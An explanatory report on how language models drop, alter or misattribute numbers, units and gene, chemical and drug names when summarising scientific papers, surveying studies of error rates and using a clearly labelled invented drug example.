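# Keeping numbers and technical names intact when language models summarise scientific text

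## What counts as keeping a number or a technical name intact?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text, called the source, while preserving its main content. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues, now do much of this work, including for scientific papers. Scientific text is difficult to summarise because so much of its content is in numbers (doses, concentrations, test results) and in names whose exact characters matter, such as gene symbols and chemical names. One wrong character in a number or name can change or even reverse a finding while leaving the sentence readable.

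There are two common ways to build a summary. Extractive summarising selects words, phrases and sentences from the source and assembles them, while abstractive summarising writes new text that paraphrases the source (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020). Language models write abstractively, although they often stay close to the original wording. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024), Cao, Raman and colleagues studied summaries of company reports by two 2023 models, Claude 2 and GPT-4, and found that between 31% and 42% of the sentences were almost verbatim excerpts. Even when a model repeats the source, it writes the passage out again in tokens, the units in which it reads and writes text, rather than pasting it. A token is often only a piece of a word or number, so a figure such as 45.1 may take several tokens,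 and the model has to get each of them right.

The usual standard for a summary is faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, whether or not the source is correct. If a paper misprints a dose, a faithful summary repeats the misprint. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that this standard is practical because one can check a summary against its source without a separate record of the facts.

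A summary can also be unfaithful to its source even when everything in it is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a machine-written summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was right, but the news article did not contain it. They favoured allowing such additions when they are true and improve the summary, but noted that researchers had no consensus on this. Their own results are in tension with that position, since over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the source was wrong. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the percentage is no guide to current models. Still, allowing true additions seems hard to defend for numbers in scientific text, because someone who reads a figure in a summary of a paper will assume it is that paper's figure.

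### An invented example

This report often uses three technical terms. A p-value is the probability of getting a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis being tested, which is usually that there is no effect. A 95% confidence interval (CI) is a range of effect sizes from a procedure that, in valid applications, captures the true size 95% of the time. Both definitions follow *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016). *In Silico Insights* defines a drug's IC50 as the concentration at which it halves the activity of its target, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

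The following source passage is invented:

> In 212 adults, drug A (2.5 mg a day) lowered the marker by 0.37 mmol/L against placebo (95% CI 0.02 to 0.72; p = 0.038). It inhibited EGFR-T790M with an IC50 of 2.3 nM and EGFR-L858R with an IC50 of 45.1 nM.

So is this deliberately flawed summary of it:

> Drug A lowered the marker by about 0.4 mmol/L (p below 0.05) and was most potent against EGFR-L858R (IC50 2.3 nM).

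The units are millimoles per litre and nanomolar, both measures of concentration. EGFR is a real gene for a growth factor receptor, and the codes after the hyphen name two real mutations. T790M means methionine (M) has replaced threonine (T) at position 790 of the protein, and L858R means arginine (R) has replaced leucine (L) at position 858. Names like these are technical identifiers, meaning that their exact characters determine what they refer to.

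The summary reads smoothly, but it pairs the lower IC50 with the wrong mutation and so draws the wrong conclusion about the drug's potency. In the source, the drug is about twenty times more potent against T790M than against L858R (45.1 divided by 2.3). Both "2.3 nM" and "EGFR-L858R" appear in the source exactly as they do in the summary.

### The parts of a reported value

A reported value includes its unit and context as well as its digits. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025), a pair of datasets used to train programs to find measurements in text, splits a quantity into value and unit and links it to a measured entity and a measured property. It also allows for qualifiers, such as a time or a method, and modifiers, such as "approximately" or "at least". Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026) say in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* that a biomedical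 value also needs its population, conditions, uncertainty and comparison group.

A summary can get any one part wrong while keeping the others intact. In the table, "comparator" means the sign or word that relates a number to what it describes (=, less than, about). Clinical writers often use "comparator" for the comparison group, here placebo, which the table lists under condition.

| Part | In the source | How it can fail alone |
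|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.37 mmol/L | 0.73 mmol/L |
| Unit | 0.37 mmol/L | 0.37 µmol/L, a thousand times less |
| Comparator | p = 0.038 | p > 0.038 |
| Precision | 45.1 nM | "about 50 nM" |
| Uncertainty | 95% CI 0.02 to 0.72 | No interval, so that 0.37 looks settled |
| Thing measured | 2.3 nM for EGFR-T790M | 2.3 nM for EGFR-L858R |
| Condition | Against placebo, at 2.5 mg a day | A fall of 0.37 mmol/L "from baseline" |

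The errors in the last two rows are the hardest to catch, because the digits and the unit are all correct. A narrative review by Babaiha and colleagues, which does not measure error rates, lists typical failures of this sort when language models extract values from papers. A model may attach a value to the wrong endpoint (the outcome that a trial measures), confuse a baseline reading with a follow-up reading, or extend a result for a subgroup to all the patients. The layout of papers makes this worse, because the dose may appear in the methods section, pages away from the outcome it belongs to.

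### Omission, alteration, misattribution and unsupported addition

An omission is a value or name in the source that the summary leaves out. The flawed summary omits the dose, the number of adults, the placebo group, the confidence interval, EGFR-T790M and the 45.1 nM value. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only if the reader needs what is missing. The missing interval matters a good deal here because it extends to 0.02 mmol/L, which is hardly any effect, and without it a reader can't tell how uncertain the benefit is.

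An alteration is a value or name that appears in a changed form with a changed meaning, such as "0.73 mmol/L" for 0.37 mmol/L or "EGFR-T970M" for EGFR-T790M. Changing a single letter, as in "2.3 mM" for 2.3 nM, can multiply a concentration by a million.

A misattribution attaches a value from the source to the wrong group, measure or finding. For example, a summary might pair 2.3 nM with EGFR-L858R when the source contains both but pairs each with something else. This error could also count as a change to the mutation's name, but misattribution is the more natural description because both the name and the value appear in the source. Nobody can tell from the text alone which mistake the model made.

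An unsupported addition is a value or name with no basis in the source. If the summary had continued "over 12 weeks", the duration would be an unsupported addition, even if the trial had lasted twelve weeks. A value or name that a reader can work out from the source is not an unsupported addition. Maynez and colleagues exclude both paraphrase and inference from their definition of a hallucination, the common term for unsupported content in a model's output. Under that definition, "about twenty times more potent against EGFR-T790M" would be faithful, although "twenty" does not appear in the source.

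Some errors fall into more than one class. Zhao and colleagues show a news article about a volcano that had killed more than a dozen people in a 2014 eruption. The machine summary changed the figure to at least 11 and attributed the deaths to the new eruption.

Cao and colleagues use slightly different categories. They sort wrong numbers in summaries into fabricated numbers, arithmetic errors, rounding errors and "context mismatch", their term for misattribution. For example, a profit of 75 million might appear as a debt of 75 million. Context mismatch was the most common error in all three models they annotated, though the sample was small (one annotator checked summaries of 20 reports for each model). Their scheme doesn't cover omissions, because the annotator looked for each number from the summary in the report, not the reverse.

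Newer evidence from a related task supports treating misattribution as a separate class. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents, which are systems that run experiments and write up the results. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that was in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The proportion may well be lower when a model summarises a single paper, because these agents draw on thousands of stored results, in which different quantities often have the same value.

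### Which changes are harmless

Many changes of form don't change the meaning. If a source gave the daily dose as 2500 micrograms, "2,500 micrograms" and "2.5 mg" would both be faithful, and 370 µmol/L is the same fall in the marker as 0.37 mmol/L. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had two people compare 80 machine rewrites of journal abstracts with the originals. The resulting list of patterns separates "changed notation" from "dropped details" and "added or altered content". One rewrite had "200 mA cm⁻²" where the original had "200 mA/cm2", which changes only the notation. Another described a titration procedure (a way of measuring concentration) that the original didn't mention.

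Whether a change is harmless can depend on what the number measures. Nakajima and Mizuno also counted numbers automatically, by exact match, and they note that this method counts 0.37 rewritten as 37% as a loss. That is too strict for a proportion, since the two mean the same, but rewriting a marker level of 0.37 mmol/L as 37% would be a serious error.

Rounding is more difficult. Too many digits burden the reader, as Cole (2015), in *Too many digits*, argues, and a summary is a natural place to drop some. For a difference between two means, Cole recommends enough decimal places to show the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, to one or two significant digits. One can recover the standard error in the example from the confidence interval. A 95% interval usually spans about 3.92 standard errors, so

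(0.72 − 0.02) / 3.92 ≈ 0.18 mmol/L.

To two significant digits that is 0.18, so the value should be given to two decimal places, as 0.37. To one digit it is 0.2, which makes 0.4 acceptable, so "about 0.4 mmol/L" is fair rounding. Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012*, reaches much the same rule for means by a different route.

Rounding the confidence interval to one decimal place would also distort it. The interval 0.02 to 0.72 becomes 0.0 to 0.7, which no longer excludes the possibility of no effect. Cole gives a similar published example, a hazard ratio (a comparison of how fast events occur in two groups) of 0.03. Inverted, the unrounded ratio could be anything from 29 to 40. Rules that fix the number of decimal places regardless of a number's size cause this problem for small values.

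If a summary replaces p = 0.038 with "P below 0.05", the statement is true, but it would also be true of 0.049 or 0.0001. Greenland and colleagues object to splitting a continuous measure into two categories at 0.05 in this way. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, a set of recommendations for a dental research journal, asks for at least two figures, which would keep 0.038, while Cole would round up to 0.04. Neither would accept the bare threshold for a value of this size. It seems fairest to call the change a loss of precision, since the summary's statement about the p-value is much vaguer but not false.

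People and models can draw the line between rounding and error in different places. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of how papers misreport the works they cite, describes a model checking a citation that gave the difference between 1593 and 1315 as 300. The model correctly computed 278 but accepted the citation as "a reasonable approximation", while the study's own classification treats it as a numeric error. Rounding 278 to 300 and rounding 0.37 to 0.4 both raise the figure by about 8%. But the standard error of 0.18 makes the second digit of 0.37 nearly worthless, whereas all the digits of an exact count are meaningful.

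### Why numbers need separate attention

Zhao and colleagues focused on quantities and built HERMAN, a system that prefers summaries whose quantities are supported by the source, partly because readers are unlikely to notice a wrong figure unless it is wildly inaccurate. They did not test this observation on readers, but it makes sense, because a number with a wrong digit still looks valid, whereas a garbled word usually looks wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on real papers with planted errors, includes a ratio changed from 0.34 to 0.35 and a galaxy count changed from 47279 to 47269. Even its "clear" errors include −1.5 changed to −5.1, which only a reader who knew the subject or checked the rest of the paper would be likely to question.

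Knowing the subject may not be enough to catch statistical errors in a summary. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding of p-values and confidence intervals among clinicians, researchers and even statisticians. Someone unsure what a confidence interval means is less likely to notice when the one in a summary contradicts its p-value.

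Language models also do not reliably mark a text down for wrong figures. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports a test in which language models reviewed papers with five numbers that contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviews may have repeated a wrong value while describing the paper, without the model having noticed the contradiction.

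Missing values are even harder to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Seven is a small number and the reviewers were programs, but a person who reads only the flawed summary of drug A has the same difficulty, because nothing in it indicates that there was a second IC50 of 45.1 nM.

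## How often do current models drop or change numbers?

The largest direct count comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, the source of some of the examples above. They took 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 language model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite each one. Fourteen of the versions are from OpenAI, five from Alibaba, four from Meta and none from Anthropic or Google.

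Nakajima and Mizuno mainly studied whether software can recognise AI-written abstracts, but they also counted numbers to check that the rewriting had not badly damaged the content. For each abstract, they calculated number recall, the share of distinct numerals in the original that reappeared in the rewrite. Average recall ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, released April 2025) to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer (Meta, August 2026). They did the same for capitalised terms, a rough stand-in for names and technical terms, and the averages ranged from 0.704 for GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI, June 2026) to 0.870 for Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, September 2024).

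### What the averages hide

An abstract without numerals automatically scores 1, because there is nothing to lose. Only 2,707 of the 4,000 abstracts contain any numerals, so the other 1,293 raise every model's average. One can take them out again:

(0.748 × 4,000 − 1,293) / 2,707 ≈ 0.63

(0.904 × 4,000 − 1,293) / 2,707 ≈ 0.86

The same correction for capitalised terms makes less difference, because most abstracts contain some.

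| | Abstracts containing any | Average share kept, all abstracts | Average share kept, where there is something to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 2,707 of 4,000 | 0.748 to 0.904 | About 0.63 to 0.86 |
| Capitalised terms | 3,451 of 4,000 | 0.704 to 0.870 | About 0.66 to 0.85 |

When an abstract contained numbers, the worst version lost more than a third of them on average, and the best lost about a seventh.

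The abstracts without numerals also make the medians look more reassuring than they should. The median share of numerals kept is 1 for all 23 versions, so at least half of each version's rewrites count as having kept every numeral. But most of that half are rewrites of abstracts that had no numerals to keep. The median would still be 1 if the rewrites kept every numeral in only about 700 of the 2,707 abstracts that have any, roughly a quarter, though the true proportion may well be higher.

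These abstracts also contain few numbers. Those with any numerals typically have two distinct ones, so losing one halves the score. A results section can contain far more, and the loss rate there could be quite different.

The results also depend on the prompts, neither of which asked the model to keep numbers. Each model first compressed the abstract into bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract of up to 250 words for a general reader. Writing for a general reader is a reason to leave some numbers out. The model also did not see the original at the second step, so any number missing from the bullet points was lost. The first step is close to ordinary summarising, so the results are a reasonable guide to what happens when someone asks for a summary without mentioning numbers, but a poor guide to what a more careful prompt can achieve.

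Lack of space does not explain all of the loss, since 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than the originals. Qwen3.8's rewrites were 36% longer on average, but it must still have lost at least about 14% of numerals where the original had any, because Muse-Glimmer lost about that share and no version kept more. Lack of space may have contributed to the loss for Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote the shortest rewrites on average and lost the most numerals.

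The score can be too harsh because exact matching counts some harmless changes of form as losses. It can also be too lenient, since exact matching ignores invented numbers and counts a number as preserved even when the rewrite attaches it to the wrong thing, such as the 2.3 in the flawed summary of drug A.

The two people who compared 80 of the rewrites with their originals independently noted missing details and changed notation. Some changes were harmless, such as spelling out "π → π*", the symbols for a kind of electronic transition, as "pi to pi*". Others were harmful. One rewrite left out the name of a method, "Amino acid-coded mass tagging (AACT)", and another dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, which counting numerals would not reveal. The readers listed the kinds of change but didn't count how often each occurred, so nobody knows what fraction of the missing numerals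 had only changed form.

### Errors in reported results

A summary can keep a number but attach it to the wrong result, and counting the numerals that reappear would miss this error. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) checked for it on a harder task in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*. In August 2025 they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high the 2021 version of a German guideline for treating peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, and asked for an update based on newer evidence. Both models had web search and had to find the trials themselves. The researchers then compared the trial results in the drafts, such as hazard ratios and median survival times, with the original publications. They counted a result as correct only if both the number and its clinical context matched.

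Gemini got 20 of 23 results right (87%) and o4-mini-high got 16 of 26 (62%). With so few results, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 68% to 95% for Gemini and 43% to 78% for o4-mini-high) and they overlap, so the gap between the models is uncertain. Most of o4-mini-high's errors came in the second half of its draft, where it got 5 of 13 results right, compared with 11 of 13 in the first half.

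Knauer and colleagues also found 15 places where o4-mini-high had taken the wrong data from a study, including cases where it misattributed one real trial's results to another. They found 12 entirely invented studies as well.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for summaries of a single paper. The models had to search for evidence and combine many trials, and about a fifth of the sources they cited were news reports, so some wrong figures may have come from a bad source rather than from bad copying. But the test was lenient about omissions, because the researchers scored only the results that a draft stated and did not penalise it for leaving out important ones.

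The same team also tested several models on one trial at a time. The models received only the names of 80 landmark studies, not the text, and had to look up or remember details such as the number of participants and the main results. The best score was 99.2%. This test was easier, because an answer could earn half credit with a participant count up to 5% off or an effect size up to 10 percentage points off. Despite the differences between the tests, the gap in scores is large enough to suggest that much of the trouble starts when a model combines many studies in one long document.

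Newer models also make mistakes on a single paper. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked five models to write an abstract of that very paper, which none of them could have seen in training. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The five abstracts contained eight errors, and half of the errors involved a number or a technical name:

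- Claude's abstract mentioned eight linguistic metrics, but the paper uses seven.
- Claude's abstract also replaced Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, with Cohen's kappa, a different measure. It kept the threshold of 0.7, so the number was right but belonged to another statistic.
- Qwen's abstract gave a gap of 0.08 to 0.13 for one fact-checking method. The paper reports 0.04 to 0.13 across four methods and no separate range for any of them.
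- Gemini's abstract turned the name of a fact-checking method, FaStFact, into FactCheck, the name of a different tool.

The models made these errors even though they were prompted to preserve quantities and technical terms. One paper is far too little evidence to estimate an error rate, and people checking summaries of their own work are likely to catch errors that others would miss. But the abstracts were at most 200 words long, so the errors are hard to excuse.

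Summaries of clinical trials seem to have similar problems. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested trial summaries for several audiences. One annotator rated 51 pairs of outputs for factual accuracy and gave them an average of 2.29 out of 3.

### Are numbers more often missing or wrong?

In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe using OpenAI's models to summarise clinical trial abstracts in a medical newsletter for hospital doctors. When the prompt was "Summarize this abstract", 44.8% of 96 summaries gave the correct sample size. With a prompt that listed the items to include, 85.4% did.

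The score counts a missing sample size and a wrong one as the same failure. Most failures under the plain prompt were probably omissions, because listing the items is much more likely to fix omissions than misread numbers. A later check counted wrong sample sizes separately and found one in 30 summaries from September and October 2025 (3.3%). With so few summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. The two checks also covered different summaries, and each had a single reviewer. Even so, 3.3% is far below the 55.2% failure rate under the plain prompt.

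Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, found a similar pattern in a related task. They had four models and a panel of experts fill in a questionnaire about 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. The study's preprint reports 67 omissions in GPT-5's free-text answers and 68 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with no fabricated or distorted statements in either. Of the two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had two fabricated or distorted statements and GPT-5 Nano had seven. These counts cover all kinds of information, not only numbers. The experts' answers, used as the benchmark, were also far from complete, since GPT-5 included 62 details from the papers that were missing from them.

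Omissions are also common in summaries of hospital stays. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that a program had flagged in 25 model-written summaries. They agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them, with an average of 2.84 per summary. They reviewed only ten possible omissions for each summary, so there may have been more. When a language model did the flagging, the clinicians agreed on an omission in only 12 of the same 25 summaries.

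The number of omissions a study finds depends a lot on how it looks for them. *One note in three* (2026) makes this point about AI scribes, programs that draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In one earlier audit, omissions made up 76.3% of all errors. Their share in *One note in three* was far lower, largely because few suspected omissions passed its verification step (6.1%, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications). If suspected omissions had passed at the same rate as suspected fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error. Omissions may be harder to confirm because the reviewer has to judge whether the missing detail mattered.

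When models summarise scientific papers, they still seem to omit numbers more often than they get them wrong, probably by a wide margin when the prompt doesn't say which values to include. Wrong values seem fairly rare when a model summarises one abstract, but they were much more common in the guideline drafts, where between 13% and 38% of the stated results were wrong.

### Are newer models better?

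Older models made similar errors. In *New Paradigm for Evaluating Scholar Summaries*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written abstracts of papers in biomedicine, physics, mathematics and computer science. They found that GPT-3.5 often left out critical statistics, tended to write a long background section and included far fewer numbers than the other models. In one of their examples, a machine-written abstract reversed a finding by changing a single word. It linked low zinc levels to "hypervitaminosis D" (too much vitamin D), when the original said "hypovitaminosis" (too little).

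Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT on the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions. Fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's summaries disagreed with the source when it received only the objectives and main results. It made more errors when it received most of the abstract. One summary in the study mentioned four trials when the source had two.

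Older models seem to have extracted numerical results less accurately than descriptive details. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o extracted background information from studies without error 81.6% of the time, but outcome data only 64.4% of the time.

Newer models may alter much less, but comparing these figures with the absence of distortions in GPT-5's answers cannot show this, because the tasks and the scoring differ too much. Nakajima and Mizuno gave old and new models the same task, and the best and worst results do not suggest steady progress. Muse-Glimmer, the newest of the 23 versions, kept the most numerals, but Llama 4 Maverick, which kept the fewest, is newer than GPT-4 and several other versions that did better. For capitalised terms, one of the newest versions did worst and one from 2024 did best.

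A low score for capitalised terms doesn't necessarily mean a model is weak, however. The prompt asked for an abstract that a general reader could follow, and a model that followed this instruction closely would replace some technical names with plainer words. The same could be true of numbers, to a lesser extent. Writing for a general reader doesn't justify wrong values, so a fall in alterations would be better evidence of progress than a fall in omissions.

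Models of a similar age can also differ widely. In *Sci-Surf* (2026), a system that writes blog-style digests of papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.22 critical errors per digest, while two Qwen models averaged more than 2. These counts include all kinds of factual errors, not just those involving numbers. They were also made by a language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of human readers (a correlation of 0.61 for overall faithfulness). Even so, the roughly ninefold difference suggests that testing models on the task is a better way to choose one for scientific summaries than relying on release dates.

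### How do human summarisers compare?

None of these studies measures how many numbers people lose when they summarise a paper, so the human baseline is indirect. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote short literature summaries, then graded one another's summaries and those of three models without knowing who had written which. Each summary started with 10 points for correctness and lost one for each flaw. The specialists' summaries averaged 9.14, those by Anthropic's Sonnet 9.12 and those by GPT-4o 8.16. The specialists had an average of 21.9 years' experience, and graders still found nearly one flaw per reading in their summaries. Their summaries lost the fewest points for misinterpreting the literature, while Sonnet's lost the fewest for made-up content.

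Liu and colleagues found that human raters considered human-written summaries more faithful than those of all five models. But when automatic checks of lay summaries of scientific papers used only the paper itself, the human summaries scored below all five models. They did better when the checks also allowed evidence from outside the paper. Liu and colleagues explain that human writers more often add outside information to give context. Under this report's definition of faithfulness, these additions count against a summary even when they are true.

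Tang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They found fabricated errors at a rate of 28% in human-written summaries, but warned that they had checked them only against the abstracts of the reviews, so some of the supposed fabrications may have been in the full text. In one case, the abstract did not mention how severe the patients' disease was, but the full review did. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence that people invent more than models.

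People also leave out a great deal. Liu and colleagues' own abstract mentions five datasets and five models but none of the paper's numerical results. It is a normal abstract, but it would score close to zero for number recall. In Lyu and Ke (2025), *Not too long do read*, researchers' one-sentence summaries of biomedical papers averaged 25 words and had 5.56 named entities (such as people, places and dates) per 100 words, or only one or two per summary. Summaries by five open-weight models had between 3.46 and 6.30 per 100 words, so the models were not consistently vaguer than people. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records as better than other clinicians' summaries at avoiding important omissions.

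Researchers make numerical errors in their own papers, too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The analysis used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported beside them. A paper can contain dozens of p-values, so the error rate per p-value is much lower. Still, a wrong p-value in a summary may have been wrong in the source.

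## How do gene, chemical and drug names go wrong?

Abstractive summarising depends on synonyms. A model can safely replace "decreased" with "fell", but it can safely replace one technical identifier with another only if a naming authority has recorded them as equivalent.

For human genes, that authority is the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC). According to *A standardised nomenclature for long non‐coding RNAs*, the committee gives each gene a short symbol, a descriptive name and a stable HGNC ID, and keeps the old symbol on record when it introduces a new one. Drugs have several legitimate names. Smith Marsh's *Overview of Generic Drugs and Drug Naming* distinguishes the chemical name, which describes the drug's structure, from the generic name, which an official body assigns, and the brand name, which is a trademark.

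Even a gene's recorded aliases (alternative names) can be ambiguous. *ENQUIRE automatically reconstructs, expands, and drives enrichment analysis* describes a program that finds gene names in papers. Its developers removed aliases such as MRI, NMR and TEM because they are also abbreviations for experimental techniques. Some other aliases belonged to more than one gene, so each was either assigned to a single gene or dropped.

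Language models are unreliable at inventing alternative names. In *Bridging Lexical Divergence* (2026), a model generated new aliases for scientific terms, and a program used them to link passages of text to those terms. Only 72% of the links were correct before filtering. A summariser should do much better because it isn't told to invent names, but the result is a good reason not to let a model vary the names in a text.

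### Changes that produce another valid name

| Kind of change | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | CO and Co | Carbon monoxide and cobalt |
| Species | TP53 and Trp53 | A human gene and its mouse counterpart |
| Mutation code | EGFR-L858R and EGFR-T790M | The first makes lung tumours sensitive to early EGFR-blocking drugs, the second makes them resistant |
| Old and new symbol | MARCH1 and MARCHF1 | The same gene before and after a renaming |
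| Positional prefix | 1,1,1-trichloroethane and 1,1,2-trichloroethane | Two solvents, the second much more toxic |
| Stereochemical prefix | Dextromethorphan and levomethorphan | Mirror-image molecules, one a cough medicine and the other a strong opioid |
| Salt form | Amlodipine and amlodipine besylate | A drug and the heavier salt that tablets contain |
| Brand and generic name | Zoloft and sertraline | One company's product and its active ingredient |
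| General term | "A statin" and atorvastatin | A class of drugs and one member of it |

A spell-checker with a scientific dictionary would accept every name in the table. As with numbers, whether a change does harm depends on the context. Separate committees name human and mouse genes, although *Gene family matters* describes how they coordinate their work. By convention, human gene symbols are all capitals, while mouse symbols usually have only an initial capital. A summary that "corrects" Trp53 to TP53 can therefore make an experiment in mice look like a finding about people.

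Changing or omitting a drug's salt form can also make a dose wrong, even when the number is copied correctly. About 6.9 mg of amlodipine besylate contains 5 mg of amlodipine, so a summary that keeps the 6.9 mg and drops "besylate" overstates the dose by nearly 40%.

Replacing "atorvastatin" with the general term "statin" loses precision but is not an error. Lay readers often need the general term, as in the abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno had models rewrite.

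### Spreadsheets and gene names

Biologists had trouble with altered identifiers long before language models. Microsoft Excel converts some gene symbols to dates when a user opens or pastes a list, so that SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". It also treats some database codes as numbers, turning 2310009E13 into 2.31E+13.

In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) screened supplementary Excel files from 18 journals and confirmed each suspected error by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted name. The errors were in 987 files, and 166 of those had no other information, such as an accession number, that would let a reader work out the original gene.

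The problem persisted after that survey. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found converted names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%) published between 2014 and 2020. The yearly rate stayed between 28% and 33%, so the publicity around the first survey seems to have made little difference. The overall rate is higher than in the first survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the second survey covered many more journals and also detected dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store them. Both rates count papers with at least one error, and a gene list can have thousands of entries, so the share of names affected is far smaller.

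The HGNC eventually renamed 27 genes (*The importance of being the HGNC*), having concluded that advising people to change their Excel settings would not work (*Genenames.org*). MARCH symbols now begin with MARCHF, MARC symbols with MTARC and SEPT symbols with SEPTIN, and DEC1 became DELEC1.

Old symbols were still causing errors in 2022. *Gene Updater*, which describes a repair tool, reports that 28 of 81 gene-name files published that June contained date errors. The tool could repair most of them, but "Mar-01" can stand for either MARC1 or MARCH1, and nobody can tell which without a description of the gene.

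When a spreadsheet turns gene names into dates, the errors are easy to find because sorting the column groups the dates together. A language model is more likely to write the symbol of another real gene, which looks normal.

### Wrong names in model-written text

The evidence closest to summarising comes from a dataset for training search engines, in which a language model wrote short queries restating the main points of scientific passages. *REPAIR* (2026) lists five incorrect queries. One used "bcl1" for a passage about BCL2, but BCL1 is an alias for the gene that encodes cyclin D1, a protein unrelated to BCL2. Another replaced sucrose with fructose, and a third was about diabetes when the passage described a device for treating obesity.

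A fourth query named the enzyme CDK6, which *REPAIR* treats as a mistake for CDK4. This example is less convincing because the passage mentions inhibiting "CDK4/6", meaning both enzymes. All five examples come from a manual inspection of a small part of the 2024 dataset. They show that models make such swaps when restating a text, but not how often.

More recent tests have measured how well models write identifiers from memory. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write structured records on biological topics without tools, then checked the identifiers against public databases. Thirteen of the 30 drug records (43%) contained an error:

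- Six had the wrong ID in ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, or the wrong tautomer (a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place).
- Four had the wrong stereochemistry.
- Two had an invalid DOI, the code that identifies a paper.
- One had a ChEMBL ID that does not exist.

There were no errors in ten records on proteins, ten on gene editing and ten on large-scale molecular data. This suggests that chemical identifiers are harder for the model than gene and protein identifiers, but for each topic, zero errors in ten records is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%.

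Medical codes seem to be at least as difficult. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary that gives each concept a numeric code. When the models could not look codes up, between 18% and 54% of the codes they wrote were invalid.

These rates are probably much higher than those for summaries, because a summariser can copy an identifier from the source instead of recalling it. They are more relevant when a summary adds an identifier that isn't in the source.

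There seems to be no published count of how often summaries change the names of genes, chemicals or drugs. The direct evidence is isolated cases, such as the abstract that turned "hypovitaminosis" into "hypervitaminosis". Audits of model-written text don't always look for such errors. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) checked 501 medical texts that a model had rephrased. It flagged invented facts, altered negation and changed clinical relations, but had no separate category for altered names.

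### What models know about names

A model that knows a field's names well might be less likely to confuse them. *SciHorizon-GENE* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on human genes. GPT-5 scored highest on questions about genes' full names, with 67.7 out of 100. On questions about synonyms, DeepSeek Chat scored highest, with 89.6, and GPT-5 scored 83.9. Models did worse on rarely studied genes, many of which have only a provisional symbol made up of "LOC" and a number. Human readers are also least likely to notice when these genes' names are wrong.

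In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models to convert gene codes from the Ensembl database into ordinary gene symbols. GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time from memory and right 99% of the time with web access. GPT-4o is now an old model, but so large a difference is a strong argument for looking codes up.

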